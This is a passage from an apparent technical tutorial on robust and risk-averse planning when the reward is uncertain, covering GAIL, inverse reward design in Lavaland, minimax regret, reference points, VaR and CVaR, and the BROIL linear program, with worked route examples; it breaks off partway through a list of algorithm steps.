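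Their method, usually called GAIL, weakens the opponent by subtracting a penalty that depends on the reward it picks. In practice, the opponent is a classifier that tries to tell the learner from the expert, as in AIRL. With the penalty Ho and Ermon chose, the problem becomes

minimise over policies: (Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancies) - λ × (entropy of the policy).

The divergence measures how different two distributions are, and the entropy measures how random the policy's actions are. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) gives the same derivation, which swaps the order of the two players when the opponent can choose any reward.

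If λ is positive, every reward has exactly one best policy. In the example with the red and blue floors, an entropy bonus would make the coin toss strictly better than always taking the red route. Planning with the saddle-point reward then recovers the solution of the game. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero in all but one of their nine tasks, but this causes no problem because GAIL keeps the policy from the game instead of planning again.

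In tests in the expert's own environment, GAIL nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance on the more complex simulated robots, and it matched the expert on a humanoid. In a different environment, matching the expert's original occupancy may be impossible or pointless.

### The candidate set decides the answer

The worst-case criterion has produced a driver that outperforms its expert, an agent that nearly copies the expert, and a robot that avoids all new terrain. These results differ mostly because the methods let the opponent choose from different sets of rewards.

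Demonstrations alone don't give a usable set of rewards, because the feasible set is unbounded. If all trajectories have the same length, the opponent can subtract an arbitrarily large constant from every reward, so every policy's worst-case return is minus infinity.

Measuring regret against the optimal policy removes the constant, but the worst-case regret can still be infinite. Suppose w can take any value in the example of the robot with three routes. The regret of routes A and B grows without limit as w falls, because route C would have been better, and the regret of route C grows without limit as w rises, because route A would have been better. Lazzati and Metelli construct an environment in which every policy, including the randomised ones, has infinite worst-case regret, so minimising it doesn't rule out any of them. Limiting rewards to between -1 and 1 makes the regret finite, but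 they point out that the bias this particular limit introduces is unknown.

Worst-case regret is also harder to compute. The best possible return is a maximum of linear functions of the reward, so regret is convex in the reward. Maximising a convex function over a continuous set is hard in general. With a finite list of rewards, the learner can compute the regret for each one and take the largest.

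Worst-case planning depends on how low a reward could be, which can't be inferred from an expert's detours. The designer's choice of a lower limit on the reward therefore determines how the robot treats terrain that the expert always avoided.

A sample from the posterior is always bounded, but the worst-case choice then depends on which rewards are in the sample. If the lowest sampled value of w is -2, routes A and B tie with a lowest return of -7. A single sampled value below -3 switches the robot to route C. Since w = -20 has a probability of 0.1, it appears in a sample of ten with probability 0.65 and in a sample of fifty with probability 0.995. If its probability were 0.001, it would appear in 10% of samples of size 100 and in 63% of samples of size 1,000. Running the sampler for longer therefore makes the robot more cautious even though the posterior is the same. The mean reward does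 not drift in this way, because a larger sample only makes it more accurate.

### A written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine worst-case planning with inverse reward design, in which the evidence is the designer's written reward, called the proxy. The designer had a particular training environment in mind and may have overlooked whatever wasn't in it. The robot therefore assumes only that the proxy leads to good behaviour in that environment. If w is the vector of true feature weights, the probability that the designer writes a given proxy is

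P(proxy | w) = exp(β w · f(proxy)) / Z(w).

Here f(proxy) gives the average feature counts of a robot that follows the proxy in the training environment, and β sets how reliably the designer picks a good proxy. Z(w) is the sum of the numerator over all the proxies the designer could have written. Multiplying the likelihood by a prior P(w) and normalising gives the posterior.

If the training environment contains no lava, the feature count for lava is zero under every proxy, so the lava weight drops out of both the numerator and Z(w). Its posterior therefore equals its prior, whatever number the designer wrote for lava. If that number is 0, a robot that follows the proxy literally would treat lava as harmless, whereas this robot learns nothing about lava from it.

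Z(w) takes a lot of computation because each possible proxy requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it either by summing over a random sample of proxies or by substituting the normalising constant from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The second method amounts to following the proxy in the training environment and treating the resulting feature counts as β expert demonstrations.

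### Lavaland

"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method in Lavaland, a grid world where a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The main measure was the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava. The posterior left the weight on lava uncertain, so the worst-case planner went around it. A robot that followed the proxy literally could drive through the lava.

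The second version had two sensors, each with its own indicators for grass, dirt and target. The sensors always agreed in training, so the proxy's behaviour there constrained only the sum of the two weights for each cell type. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A robot that took the proxy literally might head for the lava, depending on how the proxy weighted the two sensors. The worst-case planner went to the cell that both sensors identified as the target.

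The last two versions had no indicator for lava. Each cell produced 50 noisy numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. The designer wanted rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and -0.2 for grass, and forgot that lava might exist. One version used a linear regression on 1,000 examples to turn the raw numbers into a proxy, and the results were about as good as with indicators. The other version first used a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target. Both robots did much worse in this version, partly because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava cell for the target.

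These experiments compared the complete method with following the proxy literally. No robot planned with the posterior mean, so the experiments don't show how much of the improvement came from the posterior and how much from the worst-case planner. If the prior on the lava weight is centred on zero, the mean weight is also zero, and a robot planning with the mean would cross lava whenever that was shorter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also chose their planner by comparing several on the first two versions, so the results on those versions may somewhat overstate its performance.

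### One reward per path or one per step

The planner draws a sample of weight vectors from the posterior and can take the minimum in two places. If φ(s) is the features of state s, the options are:

- Whole path: maximise [ min over sampled w of Σ w · φ(s) ], with the sum over the states on the path.
- Per step: maximise Σ [ min over sampled w of w · φ(s) ], with the same sum.

The whole-path minimum applies one candidate reward to the entire path, while the per-step minimum can switch candidates at every state. Suppose the robot from the earlier example, which knows that exactly one of red and blue adds -10, can take a 3-step shortcut over one red and one blue cell or a clear path of 15 steps. The shortcut returns -13 under both hypotheses and the clear path returns -15, so the whole-path planner takes the shortcut. The per-step planner subtracts 10 for each colour, gets -23 for the shortcut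 and takes the clear path, although no candidate reward gives the shortcut less than -13.

However, the per-step version is easier to compute. The minimum in each state is a fixed number that doesn't depend on the policy, so the minima form an ordinary reward function that any planner can use. The whole-path version isn't an ordinary planning problem, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest solving it with the linear program of Syed and colleagues. Both versions need a reference point from which to measure rewards.

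In their tests, the per-step minimum was substantially more robust, which they attribute to the limited number of sampled rewards. The per-step minimum only needs each type of cell to be bad in at least one sampled reward, whereas the whole-path minimum needs a single sampled reward in which every type is bad. Suppose there are five unfamiliar terrains and each has an independent 10% chance of being harmful in any sampled reward. In a sample of fifty, the probability that every terrain is harmful in at least one reward is 0.97, but the probability that all five are harmful in the same reward is 0.0005. The per-step minimum's excessive pessimism can therefore compensate for a sample that is too small. Huang and colleagues suspect that the per-step minimum is too pessimistic and apply one reward to the whole environment.

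### Avoiding good surprises

A route's lowest return depends only on the candidate reward that is worst for that route. Suppose the unfamiliar terrain in the three-route example is equally likely to have w = 50 or w = -20. Route A then returns 97 or -43, for an average of 27. The worst-case planner still takes route C, which returns -8 in either case, and it would do so even if the 50 were 5,000. This is why worst-case planning would miss the pot of gold that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention. Brown and colleagues give the example of a car so cautious that it never merges onto a busy highway.

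In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) calls the problem "blindness to success". His robot collects new environments in batches and asks a person which of several reward functions works best in each. It updates its posterior after each answer, so it can learn that an unfamiliar feature is harmless or valuable. Until then, it plans with either the lowest sampled reward in each state or the average reward minus a multiple of the variance.

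The variance penalty counts unexpectedly high rewards as risk, as well as unexpectedly low ones. Suppose a terrain is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10, so its average is 5 and its variance is 25. If the penalty is 0.25 times the variance, the robot values the terrain at -1.25 and prefers a familiar floor worth 0, even though the new terrain can't be worse. The per-state minimum would rate both at 0.

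## What the worst case is measured against

A worst-case planner compares a policy's return under one candidate reward with its return under another, so its choice depends on the zero point of each candidate. A planner that uses the mean reward doesn't have this problem, because constants added to the candidates cancel when it compares policies.

### Constants that change the choice

Suppose the robot with three routes also collects a fixed bonus or penalty at the goal, and the amount differs between hypotheses. Every route ends at the goal, so under each hypothesis it changes all three returns equally, and the best route for each value of w stays the same.

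| Constant added | Lowest return, route A | Lowest return, route B | Lowest return, route C | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | -43 | -25 | -8 | C |
| 35 if w = -20 | -8 | -7 | -8 | B |
| -100 if w = 0 | -103 | -105 | -108 | A |

The bonus raises every route's mean return by 3.5 and the penalty lowers it by 60, so the mean-reward planner chooses route B in all three rows. The worst-case planner can choose any of the routes. In the last row it takes the one with the most unfamiliar cells, because the penalty makes w = 0 the worst hypothesis for every route and the planner ignores the other two hypotheses.

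*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) describes the same fault in energy planning. If British homes switch to hydrogen heating, the country will have to pay for hydrogen infrastructure however many power stations it builds. That expense can make the hydrogen scenario the most costly one, so a planner who minimises the highest total cost may choose the number of power stations for that scenario alone, even if the choice makes almost no difference there.

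Demonstrations can't determine these constants, because an expert's choices depend only on differences between returns. Similarly, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in inverse reward design, adding a fixed vector φ₀ to all the features in the training environment leaves the posterior unchanged. But this adds w · φ₀ to the return under a weight vector w, and that constant differs between candidates.

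They illustrate the consequence with a choice between two actions, whose features are φ₁ and φ₂. If the designer subtracts φ₂ from both, action 2 is worth 0 under every sampled weight vector. The worst-case planner then chooses action 2 unless action 1 is better under every sample. For example, let φ₁ = (1, 0) and φ₂ = (0, 1), and let the two sampled weight vectors be (5, 2) and (3, 4).

| Features | Value of action 1 | Value of action 2 | Worst-case choice |
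|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 or 3 | 2 or 4 | Action 1 |
| After subtracting φ₂ | 3 or -1 | 0 or 0 | Action 2 |
| After subtracting φ₁ | 0 or 0 | -3 or 1 | Action 1 |

In every row, action 1 is better by 3 under the first sample and worse by 1 under the second. The rows differ only in where the zero is set, and designers usually choose a feature's zero for convenience.

### Three ways to set the zero

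Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that rewards need a reference point, and they compared three:

- The initial state gets a reward of 0 under every sample. If the samples disagree strongly about everything else, the robot tries to stay where it is.
- The average feature counts that the written reward produces in the training environment get a value of 0. An uncertain robot then tries to reproduce those counts.
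- The planner subtracts the log normaliser, which is the logarithm of Z in the maximum-entropy model. What remains is the log probability of a path, so the planner favours paths that compare well with the alternatives under every sample.

The training feature counts worked best as the reference point in Lavaland. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because the training and test maps were similar, so the robot could usually find a path like those it had followed in training, even with lava on the map. They expect the best choice to depend on the situation. The comparison covered only the two simplest versions of Lavaland, so it is weak evidence for other environments.

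### Three criteria

The main worst-case criteria in the literature differ only in what they subtract. Each one selects the policy that maximises

min over r in R of [ Σ u(s, a) r(s, a) - c(r) ],

where R and u are as before and c(r) is the reference.

| Criterion | Reference c(r) |
|---|---|
| Worst return | 0 |
| Worst shortfall against the demonstrator | The demonstrator's return under r |
| Worst regret against the optimal policy | V*(r), the best possible return under r |

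Adding a constant to every policy's return under r raises the second and third references by the same amount, so the constant cancels when either reference is subtracted. For the demonstrator's return, this holds only if the returns of the recorded trajectories include the constant too. Subtracting a reference doesn't change which policy a planner chooses if it uses the mean reward.

The worst return is the right criterion when a return of zero has a definite meaning. For example, if the return is an amount of money and a loss above a certain size would bankrupt the user, the user needs a floor on the return itself. An inferred reward rarely has a meaningful zero.

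Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, build the third criterion in two steps from regret(u, r), the policy's regret against the optimal policy for r:

maximum regret(u) = max over r in R of regret(u, r)

minimax regret = min over u of maximum regret(u)

They trace the criterion to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it but did not endorse it. If the minimax regret is δ and the true reward is in R, no policy can beat the learner's by more than δ. This guarantee puts no lower limit on the return itself.

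### Regret on the three routes

| Choice | Regret if w = 0 | Regret if w = -2 | Regret if w = -20 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0 | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| Route B | 2 | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| Route C | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| B with probability 1/4, C with probability 3/4 | 4.25 | 0.75 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

Route C has the lowest maximum regret of the single routes, but the robot can do better by randomising. If it takes route B with probability p and route C otherwise, its expected regret is 5 - 3p at w = 0 and 17p at w = -20. As p increases, the first falls and the second rises, so the larger of the two is lowest where they are equal, at p = 1/4. Mixing in route A instead of B would reduce the regret at w = 0 by more, but it would add too much at w = -20.

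The worst-return criterion selects route C for every trip instead of this mixture, whose expected return at w = -20 is -12.25. The mixture's regret of 4.25 is an average, as with the earlier coin toss. If w = -20, a single trip has a regret of 17 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise.

The two criteria differ more when the unfamiliar terrain might be valuable. In the earlier example where w was either 50 or -20 and the worst-return planner took route C, the maximum regrets are 35 for route A, 52 for route B and 105 for route C. A robot choosing a single route to minimise its maximum regret therefore takes route A. With -100 in place of -20, it would take route B. Regret counts missed gains as losses, so this robot takes account of possible gains that the worst-return planner ignores.

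The log normaliser is a smoothed version of the best possible return. On the three routes, it is -2.87 for w = 0, where the best return is -3, and almost exactly -8 for w = -20. Subtracting it from a return therefore gives approximately the negative of the regret, although the approximation is worse when there are many paths.

Subtracting a reference doesn't set the scale of the rewards. Suppose a designer again normalises each hypothesis so that the absolute values of its weights sum to 1, which divides the returns by 3 for w = -2 and by 21 for w = -20. The maximum regrets become 1.67 for route A, 2 for route B and 5 for route C. The robot would now choose route A, although its information about the terrain is the same.

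### When the demonstrator's return depends on w

In the original example, the demonstrator never entered the unfamiliar terrain, so its return is the same for every w. If the demonstrator took 6 steps on clear floor, the reference is -6. Subtracting this reference raises every entry in the table of returns by 6, so the planner still takes route C.

Now suppose the demonstrator worked in a different building, where every route to the goal crossed exactly one cell of this terrain, and the demonstrator took 5 steps. Its behaviour then gives no evidence about w and leaves the three hypotheses unchanged, but its return is now -5 + w. The table shows how far each route in the new building exceeds that return.

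| Route | Margin if w = 0 | Margin if w = -2 | Margin if w = -20 | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | -18 | -18 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | -3 | -1 | 17 | -3 |

The planner takes route B, which has the same feature counts as the demonstrations. If w = -20, route B returns -25 and route C returns -8, but the demonstrator would also have got -25, so the shortfall under this criterion is zero. A planner using either the worst-return or the minimax-regret criterion would choose route C instead.

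Brown and colleagues call the margin over the demonstrator "baseline regret", and they built a gridworld in which using it leads to a different policy from using the return itself. In practice the learner has access only to recorded trajectories, so Brown and colleagues estimate the demonstrator's feature counts by averaging the discounted feature totals over the demonstrations. This takes no planning, so using the demonstrator as the reference takes much less computation than using the optimal policy.

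### Is it safe to do no worse than the demonstrator?

Like Syed and Schapire's learner, a learner that can copy the demonstrator is guaranteed a margin of at least 0, as long as the true reward is among the candidates.

The same argument appears in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a fixed set of data without trying actions itself. The reference is the behaviour policy, which collected the data, and the uncertainty is about the values of actions. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that measuring against the behaviour policy guarantees a policy at least as good as that one, whatever weight the method puts on fitting the data. Maximising the worst-case return without a reference guarantees this only for some weights. *MAHALO* (2023) also found the version without a reference more sensitive to its settings. Some methods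 for training language models use a reference for similar reasons. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) scores answers relative to those of a baseline policy, and *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) centres each reward on the data before taking the minimum.

The guarantee may not hold in a new environment, where the learner may be unable to copy the demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator reached the goal in 4 steps on clear floor, but the only clear route in the new building takes 8. The best worst-case margin is then -4, so the learner is no longer guaranteed to match the demonstrator.

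One could instead compare the learner with what the demonstrator's policy would achieve in the new environment. Copying that policy would again give a margin of 0, but the learner doesn't know what the policy does in states the demonstrator never visited. The policy may also be a poor standard, because if the demonstrator's steps along a dry ledge lead to a fall when the ledge is wet, a learner that also falls would still meet it.

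Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use separate losses for imitation and for planning in a new environment. For imitation, the loss is the absolute difference between the learner's return and the imitated policy's, so outperforming that policy also counts as an error. For planning under new transition probabilities, the loss is the regret against the optimal policy under those probabilities. Regret is a better target for a learner outside the demonstrations because it depends on the best return achievable in the new environment.

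A guarantee of doing no worse than the demonstrator is therefore useful when the demonstrator is competent and the environment is unchanged, but it doesn't ensure safety in general. Brown and colleagues don't claim that their method does, and they warn that its behaviour may not match people's intuitions about what is safe.

### Options that nobody takes

Regret compares a policy with the best available alternative, so adding an alternative can change which policy the learner chooses, even if it doesn't choose the new one. Suppose w is either 0 or -4. Route A then has a maximum regret of 3, route B of 2 and route C of 5, so the robot takes route B. Now suppose someone adds a ramp, route D, that carries the robot across four unfamiliar cells in a single step. Its return is -1 if w = 0 and -17 if w = -4.

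| Route | Regret if w = 0 | Regret if w = -4 | Maximum regret | Maximum before the ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 7 | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| D | 0 | 9 | 9 | None |

The robot switches from route B to route A because of a ramp it never uses. If it can randomise, its probability of taking route B falls from 3/4 to 1/4, and it takes route A otherwise. The worst-return planner takes route C with or without the ramp. As *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) explains, adding or removing options doesn't change how a maximin rule ranks the others.

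Anderson and Zachary prove that any option strictly better than the others in at least one scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds a suitable alternative. This lets a firm bidding for a public contract influence the result by proposing a project that has no chance of winning. They also construct three options, x, y and z, for which a planner comparing two at a time prefers y to x, z to y and x to z.

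This fault is hard to remove. Anderson and Zachary consider rules that choose among three or more options by minimising a continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets. If such a rule ranks any two options independently of the others, it is equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. A learner that uses such a rule and ignores irrelevant options therefore plans with a mean reward.

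Defenders of minimax regret accept a weaker condition, that an option which is never strictly the best can't affect the choice among the others. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) includes this condition among its axioms. The ramp is the best route when the terrain is harmless, so the condition allows it to affect the choice among the other routes. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that the condition also rules out the decoy effect, in which adding a plainly inferior option changes people's choices. For a robot, though, the condition is only partly reassuring, because an engineer who adds a fast but dangerous action might make the robot bolder elsewhere, even if it never takes that action.

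### Computing the regret

With a finite sample of N rewards, all three criteria lead to a linear program like that of Syed and colleagues, but with one constraint for each sampled reward rᵢ instead of one for each feature:

B ≤ Σ u(s, a) rᵢ(s, a) - c(rᵢ).

For the worst return and the shortfall against the demonstrator, c(rᵢ) is known in advance or can be calculated from feature counts. For regret, the learner must first solve N planning problems to find the best return under each reward. That is easy in a small grid world, but not when a single planning problem takes days of training.

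*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) cites a proof that finding the minimax-regret policy over a continuous region of candidate rewards is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Regan and Boutilier start with a short list of constraints and find the policy with the lowest maximum regret under them. They then search the whole region for the reward under which that policy has the most regret, add the corresponding constraint, and repeat until the search finds nothing worse.

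Each search needs an integer program with a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair, so the exact method works only for small problems. Letting these variables take fractional values makes it much faster, and in tests on random MDPs the average error in the minimax regret was well under 10%. Like Huang and colleagues, Regan and Boutilier use the same reward at every step instead of taking the worst case at each one.

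Oh and Kim first list every policy that is optimal for at least one candidate reward. Each of these policies is optimal throughout a region of reward space, and their algorithm moves from one region to its neighbours until it has visited them all. The algorithm was orders of magnitude faster than an earlier method for producing the same list, but the list can be very long.

### Regret as a guide to what to ask

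Regan and Boutilier compared minimax regret with the worst-return criterion on 20 random MDPs, each with 50 unknown rewards. The learner began with upper and lower limits on each reward and asked a simulated user whether a particular reward was above the midpoint of its range. In the more successful version, it asked about rewards that had wide ranges and mattered either to its current policy or to the policy that would beat the current one by the most.

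The learner using minimax regret found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. The remaining ranges still totalled 67.8% of their original sum, so most of the uncertainty did not affect which policy was optimal. Its policies had much lower regret under the true reward than those of the worst-return planner. After the first few questions, they even had higher worst-case returns, because the answers had ruled out more of the relevant rewards.

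This is good evidence for using regret to choose questions, but weaker evidence about acting from demonstrations alone, because the learner could ask about any state, including states no demonstrator would have visited.

Without further questions, even the smallest possible worst-case loss may be too large. Lazzati and Metelli call this loss the "uninformativeness" of the data for a given task. In a small simulation, their algorithm had to estimate how strongly a person, Alice, preferred one driving policy to another, from six pieces of evidence about what she valued. The rewards that fitted the evidence gave answers from -0.62 to 1.02, so the evidence didn't determine which policy Alice preferred. The algorithm chose the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, while an arbitrary reward that fits could be wrong by twice as much. The true answer was 0.39.

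## Risk measures between the mean and the worst case

In the three-route example, a planner that uses the mean reward weights w = -20 by its probability, 0.1, while a worst-case planner gives it all the weight. Risk measures, which come mostly from finance, cover the range between these two. They score a policy by its returns in an unfavourable share of the posterior. The user chooses the size of that share.

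### Value at risk and CVaR

For a fixed policy, each reward in the posterior gives one return, so the posterior over rewards gives a distribution over returns. The value at risk (VaR) for the worst 20% is the highest value that the return meets or exceeds with probability at least 0.8. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) for the worst 20% is the average return over that 20%.

The worst 20% of the robot's posterior consists of the full 0.1 probability on w = -20 and another 0.1 from w = -2. The average w there is -11, so the CVaR is -25 for route A, -16 for route B and -8 for route C.

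| Share of the posterior | VaR: A, B, C | CVaR: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 5% | -43, -25, -8 | -43, -25, -8 |
| Worst 20% | -7, -7, -8 | -25, -16, -8 |
| Worst 50% | -3, -5, -8 | -13.4, -10.2, -8 |

For the worst 20%, VaR ranks routes A and B equally and puts both ahead of route C. This ranking would not change if w = -20 became w = -2,000, because VaR depends only on where the worst 20% of returns begins. CVaR also depends on how bad those returns are, so it ranks route C first.

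The CVaR for the worst 100% of returns is the mean return, and CVaR approaches the worst case as that share shrinks towards zero. Unlike the lowest sampled return, CVaR for a fixed share doesn't drift downwards as the sampler runs for longer.

### Uncertainty about the goal and bad luck

Most research on risk in planning assumes that the reward is known and measures risk over outcomes, which vary because the environment is random. Suppose the robot knows that its wheels slip on the unfamiliar terrain, and that each crossing of a cell gives 0, -2 or -20 with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The posterior then contains only one candidate reward, with an expected value of -2.6 per cell. Route B has an expected return of -7.6 under that reward, so its CVaR over the posterior is also -7.6, and the robot takes route B however cautious its settings are. But the worst 20% of trips on route B have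 an average return of -16. A user who fears one bad trip would need to apply the risk measure to the returns of individual trips instead of the posterior.

Environmental randomness is also harder to plan for. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) explains that the VaR of a sum of rewards is not the sum of their VaRs, so ordinary dynamic programming, which builds a plan one step at a time, doesn't apply. For a task of fixed length, the best action can depend on everything that has happened so far. Uncertainty about the reward doesn't cause this difficulty, because the expected return under each candidate reward is linear in the occupancy.

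In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) consider an expert whose reward varies from one occasion to the next, as an animal's dopamine response does. They infer the distribution of that reward and train a policy on the worst 5% of returns. The variation in reward would remain even with unlimited data, whereas a posterior over a fixed reward narrows as evidence about that reward accumulates.

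### Why value at risk is hard to optimise

Calculating the VaR of one policy is easy, because it only requires sorting the policy's returns under the sampled rewards. Finding the policy with the highest VaR is much harder. With 100 equally probable samples, the VaR for the worst 20% ignores the 20 samples that are worst for the policy. If the right 20 to ignore were known, a linear program could maximise the lowest return over the other 80. But there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose them, and the right choice depends on the policy, which has not been found yet.

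This difficulty arises because mixing two policies can lower the VaR. The earlier robot must choose to cross a red floor, a blue floor or neither. Suppose there is a 0.15 probability that only the red floor is harmful, a 0.15 probability that only the blue floor is, and a 0.7 probability that neither is.

| Choice | VaR, worst 20% | CVaR, worst 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Red route | -3 | -10.5 |
| Blue route | -3 | -10.5 |
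| Coin toss between them | -8 | -8 |

Each single route has a 15% chance of returning -13, which is too small to affect VaR, but the coin toss has a 30% chance of returning -8, which is large enough to affect it. A planner that improves the red route in small steps can therefore get stuck there even when a better policy exists, because the policies between the two may be worse than either.

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, proved that optimizing VaR is NP-hard in general but that some cases can be solved efficiently. In one such case, the uncertain rewards have a joint normal distribution and the transition probabilities are known. The VaR for the worst 5% is then the mean return minus 1.645 standard deviations. The VaR of a mixture of policies is at least the average of their separate VaRs, so a standard convex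 solver can find the best policy. This result may not apply to a posterior from inverse reinforcement learning, which usually consists of samples and needn't resemble a normal distribution.

### An opponent with a limited budget

CVaR doesn't have this problem, and the worst-case game from earlier explains why. Let pᵢ be the probability of sampled reward rᵢ, let u · rᵢ be the policy's return under it, and let q be the chosen share, such as 0.2. Then

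CVaR = min over weights mᵢ of Σ mᵢ (u · rᵢ), with 0 ≤ mᵢ ≤ pᵢ/q and Σ mᵢ = 1.

The imaginary opponent can still shift weight towards bad rewards, but can't multiply any reward's probability by more than 1/q. For the worst 20%, this limit is 5. The opponent can raise the weight on w = -20 only from 0.1 to 0.5, so it puts the other half on w = -2. The average is again -11.

For each choice of weights, the sum is linear in the occupancy. CVaR is the minimum of these linear functions and is therefore concave, so the CVaR of a mixture of two policies is at least the average of their CVaRs. Concavity also means that any local maximum is global.

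To write the problem as a single maximisation, Brown and colleagues use an equivalent formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced in 2000:

CVaR = max over σ of [ σ - (1/q) Σ pᵢ max(0, σ - u · rᵢ) ].

The formula takes a threshold σ and subtracts the average shortfall below it, divided by q. For route A and the worst 20%, σ = -7 gives -7 - (0.1 × 36)/0.2 = -25. Setting σ to -3 gives -29 and to -43 gives -43, so -25 is the maximum, and the σ that attains it is the VaR. Averaging all the returns at or below the VaR would give -16 instead, because w = -2 has a probability of 0.3, so the average would cover the worst 40%.

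### The BROIL linear program

Brown and colleagues' method, Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), selects the policy that maximises

λ × (expected return) + (1 - λ) × CVaR.

The parameter λ ranges from 0, where the learner considers only the tail, to 1, where it plans with the mean reward. The opponent can now multiply each reward's probability by anything from λ to λ + (1 - λ)/q. With λ = 0.5 and the worst 20% as the tail (q = 0.2), those limits are 0.5 and 3.

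The maximum inside the CVaR formula is not linear, so the program gives each sampled reward an extra variable zᵢ for the shortfall:

maximise λ Σ pᵢ (u · rᵢ) + (1 - λ) [ σ - (1/q) Σ pᵢ zᵢ ]

subject to zᵢ ≥ σ - u · rᵢ and zᵢ ≥ 0 for every sampled reward.

Larger shortfalls lower the objective, so the solver makes each zᵢ as small as the constraints allow, which is exactly max(0, σ - u · rᵢ). (The version in the paper's appendix has a plus sign before the shortfall term. With that sign the solver could raise the objective without limit.) The occupancies must also be ones that some policy can produce. For every state s, this requires

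Σ u(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) u(s′, a′),

where the first sum is over actions, the second is over all state-action pairs, and p₀ is the starting distribution. The discounted visits to a state thus equal its starting probability plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere.

The solver finds u and σ together. As before, dividing u by each state's total occupancy recovers the policy, which can choose actions at random. If either red or blue is harmful, with equal probability, the coin toss has the same mean return as either single route and a higher CVaR, so it is the best policy for any λ below 1. Its guarantee still holds only on average over the toss, because BROIL measures risk over rewards, not over the policy's own random choices.

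The linear program solved a 60-by-60 grid world in about two minutes on a laptop. Brown and colleagues compare this with an earlier CVaR method that took two hours on a grid of similar size, though that method solves a different problem, handling randomness in the environment.

The program can also use the margin over the demonstrator instead of the return. This choice matters because CVaR, like the worst case, depends on the zero point of each hypothesis's returns. If the goal gives the earlier bonus of 35 when w = -20, the three CVaRs for the worst 20% become -7.5, -7 and -8, and the robot takes route B at every λ.

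### How the two settings interact

On the original three routes, lower values of w make routes A and B worse and do not affect route C. The bad tail therefore contains the same rewards for every route, and BROIL plans as if w were a weighted average of its overall mean, -2.6, and its mean in the tail.

When the tail is the worst 20%, route B scores -7.6λ - 16(1 - λ) and route C always scores -8, so route B is better only if λ exceeds about 0.95. When the tail is the worst 50%, the average w in it rises to -5.2, and the threshold falls to about 0.85.

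| Share of the posterior | Average w in that share | Route B is best when |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | -20 | λ is above 0.98 |
| Worst 20% | -11 | λ is above 0.95 |
| Worst 50% | -5.2 | λ is above 0.85 |
| Worst 90% | -2.9 | Always |

Below the threshold the robot takes route C, and it never takes route A. The effect of a given λ therefore depends on the size of the tail. For example, λ = 0.9 selects route C with the worst 20% and route B with the worst 50%. The thresholds are high because route B's mean return is only 0.4 higher than route C's, while its return in the tail is 8 lower for the worst 20% and 2.2 lower for the worst 50%.

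### When to replace a machine part

Brown and colleagues tested the method on a standard planning problem about a factory with many ageing machines. Each machine passes through four states, and in each state the factory can replace the machine's parts or do nothing. The cost of replacement has a normal distribution. The cost of doing nothing has a gamma distribution, with a low mean but a long tail of large losses that grows as the machine ages. There were no demonstrations, so the distribution over rewards was a prior.

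The experiment sampled 2,000 reward functions and optimised for the worst 1%. At λ = 1, the policy never replaced any parts, because doing nothing is cheaper on average. As λ fell, the policy began to replace parts with some probability. At λ = 0, it replaced them some of the time in the second and third states and always in the fourth. Policies with λ below 1 had slightly lower expected returns but much better returns in the tail.

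Randomising makes more sense for a factory with many machines than for a robot on a single trip. If the policy replaces parts with probability 0.3, the factory can replace them in about 30% of its machines, so its result is close to the average.

The test shows that the program makes the intended trade-off when the distribution over rewards is correct. But the worst 1% of 2,000 samples is only 20 reward functions, so the tail estimate is fairly noisy. One conference reviewer of Brown and colleagues' paper asked how errors in the posterior samples would affect the optimised policy, and another was not convinced that CVaR is the best way to adjust caution.

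### Training a policy without a list of states

The linear program needs a list of all states and actions and a known transition function. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, adapted the objective to continuous states and unknown dynamics. Their policy is a neural network, and the algorithm improves it by repeating five steps:

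1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Score the same trajectories under every sampled reward to estimate the return vᵢ for each.
3. Find the threshold σ in the CVaR formula. The formula is piecewise linear in σ, so the algorithm only needs to try the values v₁ to vₙ.
4. Multiply the probability of each reward by λ, plus (1 - λ)/q if vᵢ is at or below the threshold.
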